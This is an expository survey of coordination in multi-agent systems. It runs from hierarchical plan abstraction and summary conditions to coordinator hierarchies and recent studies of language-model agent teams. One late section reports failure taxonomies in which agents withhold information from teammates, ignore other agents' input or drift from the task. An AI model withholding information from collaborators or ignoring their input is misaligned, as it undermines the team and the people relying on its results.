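Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, calculate the savings in an ideal case. Let f(n) be the time it takes to find a plan of n steps. Suppose an agent first finds an abstract plan of √n steps, then replaces each step with a detailed plan of √n steps. The total time is

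(√n + 1) f(√n).

If separate agents fill in the details in parallel, it falls to 2f(√n). With more levels, each abstract step expands into k steps at the next level down. One agent then needs

((n − 1)/(k − 1)) f(k),

and agents working in parallel need f(k) × log_k n. Because k is fixed, the first expression grows linearly with n and the second only logarithmically, even if f is exponential. The table gives the times for f(n) = 2ⁿ and a plan of 16 steps.

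| Levels | One agent | Agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| One (no abstraction) | 65,536 | – |
| Two (k = 4) | 80 | 32 |
| Four (k = 2) | 60 | 16 |

These savings depend on several assumptions. The number of levels has to grow with the problem, the subproblems must be equal in size, and abstraction must not make the final plan much longer. Most importantly, an agent must never have to undo a decision made at a higher level or in another subproblem. The figures for parallel work also require one agent for each of the most detailed subproblems, and little delay in handing out work and collecting results.

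The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, meets all these conditions. Its abstract versions ignore the smallest disks. In Montgomery and Durfee's tests, solution time grew exponentially without abstraction, linearly for one agent with abstraction, and logarithmically for many agents. Many of those agents were idle much of the time. For a problem with 128 steps and k = 2, the analysis implies 64 agents that are busy 28 per cent of the time on average.

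Many problems have a fixed number of levels, l. The parallel time is then proportional to f(n^(1/l)), so an exponential search remains exponential but grows more slowly.

Montgomery and Durfee also tested delivery robots, which violated several of the assumptions. Here the abstraction applied to the agents themselves. When each robot negotiated with every other robot, the process took time proportional to n³ for n robots. In the other arrangement, the robots formed four teams, each working in one quarter of the area, and leaders negotiated between teams. According to the analysis, one layer of teams should make the time proportional to n², or to n^1.5 if the teams negotiate in parallel.

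The teams finished sooner than the individuals when every package stayed within one quarter, but small groups did worse in teams when packages could go anywhere. A team then had to leave some packages at its boundary for another team to collect, and the robots had to negotiate again. The analysis assumes that this kind of backtracking does not happen. With more robots, up to 16 in these tests, negotiation between individuals became so slow that the teams were faster again.

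### Summarising every way to carry out a plan

Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, explain how to compute coarse descriptions that leave out no possible conflict. They represent each agent's plan as a tree. An "and" plan requires all of its subplans, and an "or" plan requires exactly one. Each basic action at the bottom of the tree has conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A program works up the tree and, for every abstract plan, summarizes the conditions and effects of all the ways of filling in its details.

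Each condition in a summary has two marks. The first is "must" if the condition applies however the agent carries out the plan, and "may" if it applies only under some choices. The second gives the timing: at the start, at the end, throughout, or at some point.

The program derives these marks from the subplans. In an "or" plan, a condition keeps the mark "must" only if every alternative shares it. In an "and" plan, the program drops a requirement that an earlier subplan is certain to meet, and changes it to "may" if the earlier subplan only might meet it. In one example, a factory manager makes a part in two stages. The first can use machine M1 or M2, so the summary marks M1 as "may".

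The manager will always need M2, because the second stage can use nothing else, but the program marks M2 as "may" too. It looks only at the summaries of the immediate subplans, which show that the first stage may leave M2 available for the second, but not that this happens only if the first stage has already used M2. Clement and colleagues accept this loss of information because a fully accurate summary would take as much computation as planning itself. Their program derives all the summary conditions in time proportional to at most n²c², where n is the number of plans in the tree and c is the number of conditions on each plan.

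Summaries can also include quantities such as power. In another example, a rover can drive between two points by three routes. It cannot make the trip if only 3 watts are available, but it can take some of the routes with 4 watts and any of them with 6 watts.

### Always compatible, never compatible, or unclear

Clement and colleagues use the marks in two tests. The first, CanAnyWay, passes if no agent's plan may interfere with a condition that another agent's plan may need. The agents can then fill in their details however they like. The second, MightSomeWay, fails if one plan must interfere with a condition that another must have. No choice of details can then make the plans work together, so the agents can discard that combination of plans. If the first test fails and the second passes, the agents need to add a constraint or look at more detail.

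Suppose two robots each have to carry a parcel from a storeroom to an office. Loading and unloading each take 2 minutes. The corridor between the rooms takes 4 minutes to cross and fits only one robot at a time. The first robot can also go through the lobby, which takes 10 minutes, but the second is too wide for the lobby door. The first robot's summary therefore marks the corridor "may, at some point", and the second's marks it "must, at some point".

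If each robot sets out whenever it likes, the first test fails because they might meet in the corridor. The second test passes because the first robot may take the lobby. The robots could then reach any of these agreements, all of which pass the first test:

| Agreement | Minutes until both finish | What the robots can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| The second robot starts once the first has finished | 16, or 22 if the first takes the lobby | The first robot's route |
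| The first robot takes the lobby | 14 | When each sets out |
| The first robot enters the corridor after the second has left it | 12 | When each loads its parcel |

The robots can find the first agreement from their top-level summaries alone. For the second they have to look at the first robot's two routes, and for the third at the individual steps of both plans.

MightSomeWay fails if the first robot instead has to clean the corridor, keeping it closed throughout, and the second has to use the corridor for its delivery during the cleaning. The first robot's plan must then interfere with something the second must have. If the second robot could also use the lobby, its need for the corridor would be only a "may". The test would pass, and the robots would find the lobby route by looking at their plans in more detail.

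### Which answers the agents can trust

Clement and colleagues prove that CanAnyWay is sound, meaning that plans that pass the test will work together under every refinement if the descriptions of the basic actions are correct. The test is also complete, but only with respect to the summaries. When plans fail the test, some plans with the same summaries could conflict, but the agents' actual plans might not.

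MightSomeWay can pass even when no ordering of the plans works, so only its failures are reliable. Suppose two robots each need the same charged battery and will drain it. Whichever goes first will stop the other, but neither is certain to go first, so the test finds two possible conflicts and no certain one, and it passes. Ruling out every such case might require a program to search exponentially many schedules.

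The full coordination procedure starts with the top-level plans and uses both tests. At each stage, it can order two plans, choose or rule out an alternative, or expand a plan into its subplans. Clement and colleagues report that this search is sound and complete, so it will find a coordinated plan if the agents' trees allow one. The first plan it finds may be much slower than the best one. The search can continue until it finds the best plan, but the agents then lose much of the time they saved by working with abstract plans.

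Leaving out the "may" effects would weaken the guarantee. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) turns summaries into actions for an ordinary planner but includes only the effects that are certain. A plan made of these actions can look valid even though its details conflict. The method must therefore search for a refinement that works, and it discards the plan if there is none.

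### Faster planning or faster schedules

The number of combinations to search grows quickly towards the bottom of the tree. If every plan has b subplans, there are bⁱ plans at level i, counting the top as level 0. Clement and colleagues put the number of possible solutions at roughly k^(bⁱ), where k is a constant. With b = 3 and k = 2, that is 8 at level 1, 512 at level 2 and about 134 million at level 3.

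In the factory example, three managers had to share machines, parts and transport. The program found these solutions:

| Level of the solution | Computing time | Time units to complete all three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.9 s | 210 |
| Intermediate | 69 s | 180 |
| More detailed | 667 s | 170 |

Going down to the intermediate level took 67 seconds of computing and shortened the schedule by 30 units. Going down to the detailed level took another 598 seconds and shortened it by only 10 more. If the factory waits for the program to finish, the top-level solution gives the earliest completion when a unit lasts less than about 2 seconds, the intermediate solution when it lasts between 2 and 60 seconds, and the detailed solution when it lasts longer. Faster computers would lower these thresholds.

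The gap in quality can be much larger. In an evacuation problem, two vehicles had to collect people from places on a ring of single-lane roads. Sending the second vehicle only after the first had finished took 16 steps, while the best plan took 7. Across 24 such problems, Clement and colleagues compared several ways of searching for the best plan, with a limit of 3,500 search states. The most successful methods used summaries to try the alternatives with the fewest potential conflicts first, and solved 13 problems. The best method without summaries solved 12, but on most problems it examined 10 to 100 times as many states. These counts leave out the extra work of comparing summaries at each state.

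Summaries help most when many conditions merge into one further up the tree. Clement and colleagues tested this on simulated teams of two to five Mars rovers. When the rovers competed only for a communication channel, each rover's uses of it merged into a single entry, and the planner found abstract solutions almost immediately. When they competed only for paths, few conditions merged. Summaries still helped in most of these problems, but they slowed the search in many others because the planner had to go down to the details anyway.

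The best amount of detail to send also depends on the network. Clement and colleagues consider a hypothetical case where three agents have trees with ten levels below the top and three subplans per plan. The solution lies at the fifth level, and each summary takes up 1 kilobyte. With a delay of one second per message and a capacity of 100 kilobytes per second, sending everything at once takes 41 minutes, sending one task at a time takes about 6 minutes, and sending two levels at a time takes 40 seconds. In the factory example, few conditions merged and the trees were small, so sending everything at once was usually best.

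A high-level agreement is also easier to keep when something unexpected happens. As Durfee points out, an agent can change the details of its plan without consulting anyone, as long as the new details fit the agreed abstract plan. In the delivery example, only the first agreement would allow the first robot to switch to the lobby if it found the corridor blocked.

Durfee also describes partial global planning, in which agents share only their major steps and update one another while they act. A designer sets a threshold for how far the timing of a step can shift before an agent has to tell the others. If the threshold is too low, one small change can set off a chain of minor adjustments that take more effort than they save. If it is too high, agents rely on plans that others have stopped following.

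### Abstract plans in recent systems

Coding agents that work in parallel face a similar problem, because two of them may change the same file. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), agents declare which parts of the code they will change, and a planner schedules their work to avoid overlaps. The agents' changes fitted together in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, in four when a program warned agents about conflicts, and in all nine with the planner. Warnings came too late when agents were editing at the same time.

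The planner also prevented every conflict when up to 32 agents had to rewrite the same file. Presumably the agents had to take turns, which would slow the work, as it does for robots that deliver one after the other. Scripted scenarios don't test how well a language model can predict what it will need to change.

*Claim Plane* (2026) allows for bad predictions by separating what an agent is authorised to change now from what it may need to change later. This resembles Clement and colleagues' distinction between "must" and "may", but they derive those labels from a complete list of possible actions, whereas a language model's forecast can leave something out. *Claim Plane* therefore proposes controlling what agents actually change while they work.

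*Tensor-Coord* (2026) looks for conflicts in plans that language models write in ordinary language, then asks the models to replan under new constraints. It does not need a formal description of every action, but without one it has no basis for a proof like CanAnyWay's. The paper suggests, as future work, combining its conflict detection with classical methods to get stronger guarantees.

Language models can also help build the abstract descriptions. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) draws on an earlier definition of a sound abstraction, under which any abstract plan that achieves a goal has at least one detailed version that also achieves it. CanAnyWay requires every detailed version to work. The weaker guarantee can be enough for a single agent, which can search for a version that works. Two agents that fill in their details separately need the stronger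 guarantee, because each may choose a version that works alone but conflicts with the other's choice.

In *ELHPlan* (2025), robots controlled by language models commit to chains of actions, each tied to a stated intention, and check these chains for conflicts. In tests with two to five robots, resolving conflicts took about two calls to the language model per task, a small part of the total. Without the chains, a robot had to consult the model again after every action. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (2025) found that a shared notebook and an agent directing the discussion improved plans that had to meet many constraints, but under strict step limits the overhead of coordinating could leave the agents without a finished plan.

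*Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025) uses a hierarchical planner to divide a task among agents that learn by trial and error. If one operation produces something that another needs, both go to the same agent. The agents then depend less on one another's timing, but they cannot split a long chain of linked operations to finish it sooner.

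## Giving one agent the task of coordinating the rest

Agents that coordinate through abstract plans still have to compare their plans with everyone else's. They can avoid this by putting one agent in charge. The coordinator collects the information it needs, decides who does what, and tells each agent only its own assignment. Nayyar and colleagues' imaginary coordinator knows only the information that all the agents share. A real coordinator can also use the agents' private information, but the agents have to send it.

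In the two-site game, a coordinator could send the first robot to A and the second to B, and neither would gain by disobeying if the other obeyed. The coordinator doesn't need nested models, because obedient robots act on their orders rather than on what they expect each other to do.

### How many models a coordinator needs

If each of n agents models every other agent, the group needs n(n − 1) models, not counting models nested inside other models. If one agent coordinates the rest, it needs n − 1 models and the others need none. This reduces the total from 90 to 9 for ten agents, and from 9,900 to 99 for 100 agents.

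A single coordinator still has to hold all 99 models, but a tree of coordinators can divide them. Suppose 100 workers form teams of ten, each team has a leader, and a chief coordinates the ten leaders. There are 111 agents and 110 models, because every agent except the chief has one direct superior who models it. No agent holds more than ten models. If every coordinator has b subordinates, n workers need about log n / log b layers of coordinators.

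The tree also reduces the number of combinations of actions the coordinators must compare. *Scaling Up Agent Coordination Strategies* (Durfee, 2001) points out that this number grows too fast for agents to keep up by dividing the search equally. With four actions each, 100 workers have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations, while each team of ten has about a million. If the chief also chooses among four assignments for each team, the eleven coordinators compare about 11.5 million combinations in total. But they can miss the best overall plan if workers in different teams affect one another in ways the chief's assignments don't cover.

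### Roles and partial global planning

Early designers often fixed the agents' roles in advance. According to Durfee, a role gives an agent its own area of control and identifies the agents with related roles, so the agent knows whom to contact and about what. *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* (Lesser, 1991) describes an organisational structure as a set of decisions computed beforehand. For example, a policy may name three agents that can do a certain kind of task, and an agent that needs the task done then negotiates only with those three.

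Lesser's group tested fixed roles in a simulated network of agents that tracked vehicles. One policy gave a particular agent priority whenever two could do the same task. This prevented duplicated work, but it sometimes delayed important results because the policy did not account for how busy the preferred agent was or how good its data were.

The group also compared a two-level hierarchy with a lateral organisation and found that neither was clearly better. Lesser suggests that the higher-level agent could not reason well enough to benefit from its wider view. For instance, it could not join a track covering times 3 to 5 to one covering times 6 to 10, even when the speeds and vehicle types matched.

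Partial global planning lets the division of work change while the agents work. A designated agent merges the plan summaries that affect one another. It then reorders the steps to avoid duplication and deliver results when other agents need them. It can also move tasks from overloaded agents to idle ones. The designer decides who sends summaries to whom and which agents merge them. To save time, the merging agent improves the order of steps bit by bit instead of searching for the best one.

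Decker and Lesser's *Designing a Family of Coordination Algorithms* (1995) developed a more general version in which no agent has to be in charge. Each agent schedules its own work and makes commitments to the others, such as finishing a task by time 8 with a quality of at least 45. If two agents commit to the same task, one withdraws.

These teams have no central scheduler, so comparing them with one gives an idea of how much central control helps. In 300 simulated episodes, the teams averaged 85 per cent of the scheduler's quality. The scheduler did better in 57 per cent of episodes and tied with the teams in 36 per cent. The teams achieved 1.14 times the quality of uncoordinated agents that only broadcast their results, which puts those agents at roughly 75 per cent of the scheduler's quality.

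The test gave the central scheduler a complete view of every task without requiring it to gather that information. Decker and Lesser also kept the episodes small enough for the scheduler to finish, because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of actions to schedule. On a larger problem, it might not produce a schedule in time.

### Bottlenecks, lost details and breakdowns

*A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) describes several drawbacks of hierarchies. A coordinator that receives all the raw data from a large group can become a bottleneck. Subordinates can summarise their data first, but the summaries may leave out something important. If a team leader reports that two robots have an average battery level of 50 per cent, the coordinator cannot tell whether both are half charged or one is empty. The coordinator's failure can also disrupt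 the whole organisation, and a replacement may struggle to recover the information its predecessor had gathered.

Adding layers to a hierarchy keeps coordinators from being overloaded, but each layer adds delay. Suppose 64 workers send reports, and each coordinator takes 1 second to read a report and 5 seconds to pass on a decision or summary. A single coordinator takes 69 seconds. Two layers with eight subordinates per coordinator take 26 seconds, because coordinators in the same layer work in parallel. Three layers with four subordinates each take 27 seconds, and six layers with two each take 42.

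Unlike a human manager, an overloaded software agent can copy itself and hand part of its work to the copy, as long as a processor is free to run it.

### What a lead agent has to tell its workers

Many teams of language-model agents use the same arrangement. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans a research task and creates subagents that search in parallel. At first, the lead agent gave vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and the subagents duplicated one another's work. A subagent that knows only its own assignment cannot tell that another has the same one.

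Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write more detailed instructions that covered the objective, the form of the answer, the tools to use and the limits of the task. Course slides from UT Austin apply these four headings to a software problem. The worker must find out why a published schedule is out of date and return the cause, the line of code responsible and one minimal fix. It may search only certain folders, may not edit any files, and must stop after 12 minutes or once it finds one cause that can be tested.

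A coordinator frees workers from modelling one another only if its instructions include what they would otherwise need to learn from those models. Writing these instructions and reading the results both take effort.

According to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research tests. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens, which a single agent with a larger token budget could also do.

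### Central, decentralised and independent teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with several kinds of team, using the same tools and prompts for each. They tested nine models, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, in these arrangements:

- In central teams, a coordinator directed three workers for up to five rounds.
- In decentralised teams, three agents debated as equals for three rounds.
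- In independent teams, three agents worked separately, and a program put their answers together without comparing them.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator, but the workers could also talk to one another.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed. Some of the figures for independent teams are approximate.

| Task | One agent | Central | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
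| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 55 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 56 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 21 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 17.0 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |

In a sixth test, the single agent completed 34.4 per cent of command-line tasks, independent teams 35.0 per cent and central teams 27.8 per cent. The command-line and software tests had only 20 tasks each, so small differences in them mean little.

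The financial tasks are easy to divide among workers. One can read company filings while a second looks at regulatory news and a third at operations. Crafting an item, however, may take a single agent only three moves: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. In one example, a centrally coordinated team assigned one worker to the recipe and another to the inventory. Looking up a recipe is immediate and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third worker did anything useful.

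Teams also used far more resources:

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Tokens per success (one agent = 1) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens across arrangements. But central teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall and used three times as many tokens per success, so they must have used more tokens in total.

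Teams with a central coordinator needed slightly more turns than decentralised ones, even though a coordinator needs fewer models of other agents. With three workers, this difference is too small to matter much, since three agents that all model one another need six models and a coordinator of three workers needs three. The experiments with up to nine agents covered only two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centrally coordinated teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

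### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralised teams by 7.8 and central teams by 4.4. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, not the increase in wrong answers. Averaged over the six tests, independent teams failed about 14 per cent more often than a single agent, and central teams about 3 per cent more often.

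Central teams did make fewer errors of some kinds. In 8.3 per cent of cases they left out an established fact that they needed, compared with 11.2 per cent for decentralised teams and 24.1 per cent for independent ones. So a hierarchy can lose information on the way up, but a coordinator that checks its workers' answers can recover some of it. Errors caused by coordination, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, occurred in 1.8 per cent of cases in central teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams. The hybrid figure suggests that adding conversations between workers to a hierarchy can create new confusion.

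### When to use a team

Kim and colleagues suggest using a single agent when it already completes more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because a team would then add little. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics don't support it that strongly. Under their stricter test, success is significantly higher on tasks that a single agent also does well, but the drop in benefit from extra agents on those tasks is not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The pattern is plausible and fits most of their data, but six kinds of task are too few to establish a general threshold.

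They also fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations not used in the fitting. For each of three newer models, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would do best at web research.

| Model | One agent | Central | Decentralised | Independent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 | 40 | 44 |
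| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 40 |

Central teams beat the single agent with all three models, but neither central nor decentralised teams were consistently better than the other.

It is also unclear whether the strongest model should lead. When Kim and colleagues combined a strong and a weak model from the same company on the web research task, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did 2 to 5 percentage points better than teams with the roles reversed, a small difference for 100 tasks. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) found that most of the models it tested could not sustain a coherent series of delegated steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80 per cent for the structure of its plans but completed only 30 per cent of the tasks.

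### Comparisons with equal budgets

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes two ways to compare teams with single agents. The first is to give both the same amount of computation and see which uses it better. The second is to let each run as designed and judge whether any improvement is worth the extra computation. A team that does worse in the first comparison can still be worth using if accuracy matters more than cost.

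*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes the first comparison, using questions that require linking several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or outperformed teams across three model families (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5).

The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which implies that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its sender worked from. An ideal agent that sees all the material can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only messages about it. But real models do not use long texts perfectly, so a worker given a short, relevant text may still find something that a single agent given a long one misses.

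Neither the theorem nor these experiments give a limit on how much worse a team can do. The experiments tested certain models on certain tasks, and a new model or task could give a different result.

*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports a case where a team outperformed the best single agent on a similar token budget. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the team scored 51.5, while the single agent scored 39.2 on its first attempt and 42.4 after three rounds of revising its answer, which brought its token use close to the team's. The team had a planner trained to divide up tasks and could choose from a pool of workers, so the gain may come partly from that training or from combining different models.

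*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) tested teams of language models on nine problems in a factory. The team with a coordinator solved every problem that involved rerouting conveyor belts. A team of equals used the fewest tokens and did well when a fault affected only one machine. It did worse when agents had to combine what they knew to find the fault, because none of them could replan for the whole factory.

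The coordinator also used most of its team's tokens, whereas the agents in the team of equals each used a similar share. Between 92 and 98 per cent of all tokens were input, mainly descriptions of the factory and earlier messages. The amount a coordinator has to read may therefore cause much of the bottleneck in its team.

### Do teams fail because agents know too little about one another?

If agents fail mainly because they lack knowledge of one another, giving them better models of their teammates should help a great deal. The best-known evidence on why they fail comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the study's first version covered five software frameworks and 150 tasks. Human experts identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor design or instructions, misalignment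 between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later version in which a language model labelled 1,642 records from seven frameworks.

*ToMAS* (2026) interprets misalignment between agents as a failure to track or respond properly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. That would make it a problem of missing or faulty models. But the group includes failures that need no such explanation, as *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) illustrates by applying the same categories to its own agents. Misalignment accounted for 32.3 per cent of their failures:

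| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

An agent working alone could make the two most common errors. The errors that most clearly involve another agent, ignoring input and withholding information, add up to only 2.7 per cent, or 9.5 per cent if failures to ask for clarification are included. These shares come from one system, so they do not show how common each failure is in general, but they do show that the category's name is weak evidence about the cause.

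Changing what agents know is a better test than labelling their failures. Cemri and colleagues gave agents clearer roles and improved how the team was organised, but neither change was enough to solve the problem. Automatically sharing object locations also made little difference in Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tasks. *ToMAS* notes that agents often fail to combine information even after successfully exchanging it. A better model of a teammate would not necessarily help with that.

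*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better base models will not be enough, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. The argument is reasonable, but counting failures at one point in time cannot show which will disappear as models improve.

Another difficulty is that researchers mostly study failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication problems in long discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and acknowledges that it does not cover problems in runs that ended correctly. Finding that agents withheld information in 30 per cent of failed runs, for example, would suggest that withholding contributes to failure only if it were less common in successful runs.

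A team can fail even when one of its members has the right information. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated the probabilities of events. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The second team needed someone to check the evidence at each handover, which an agent can do without knowing what the other agents believe.
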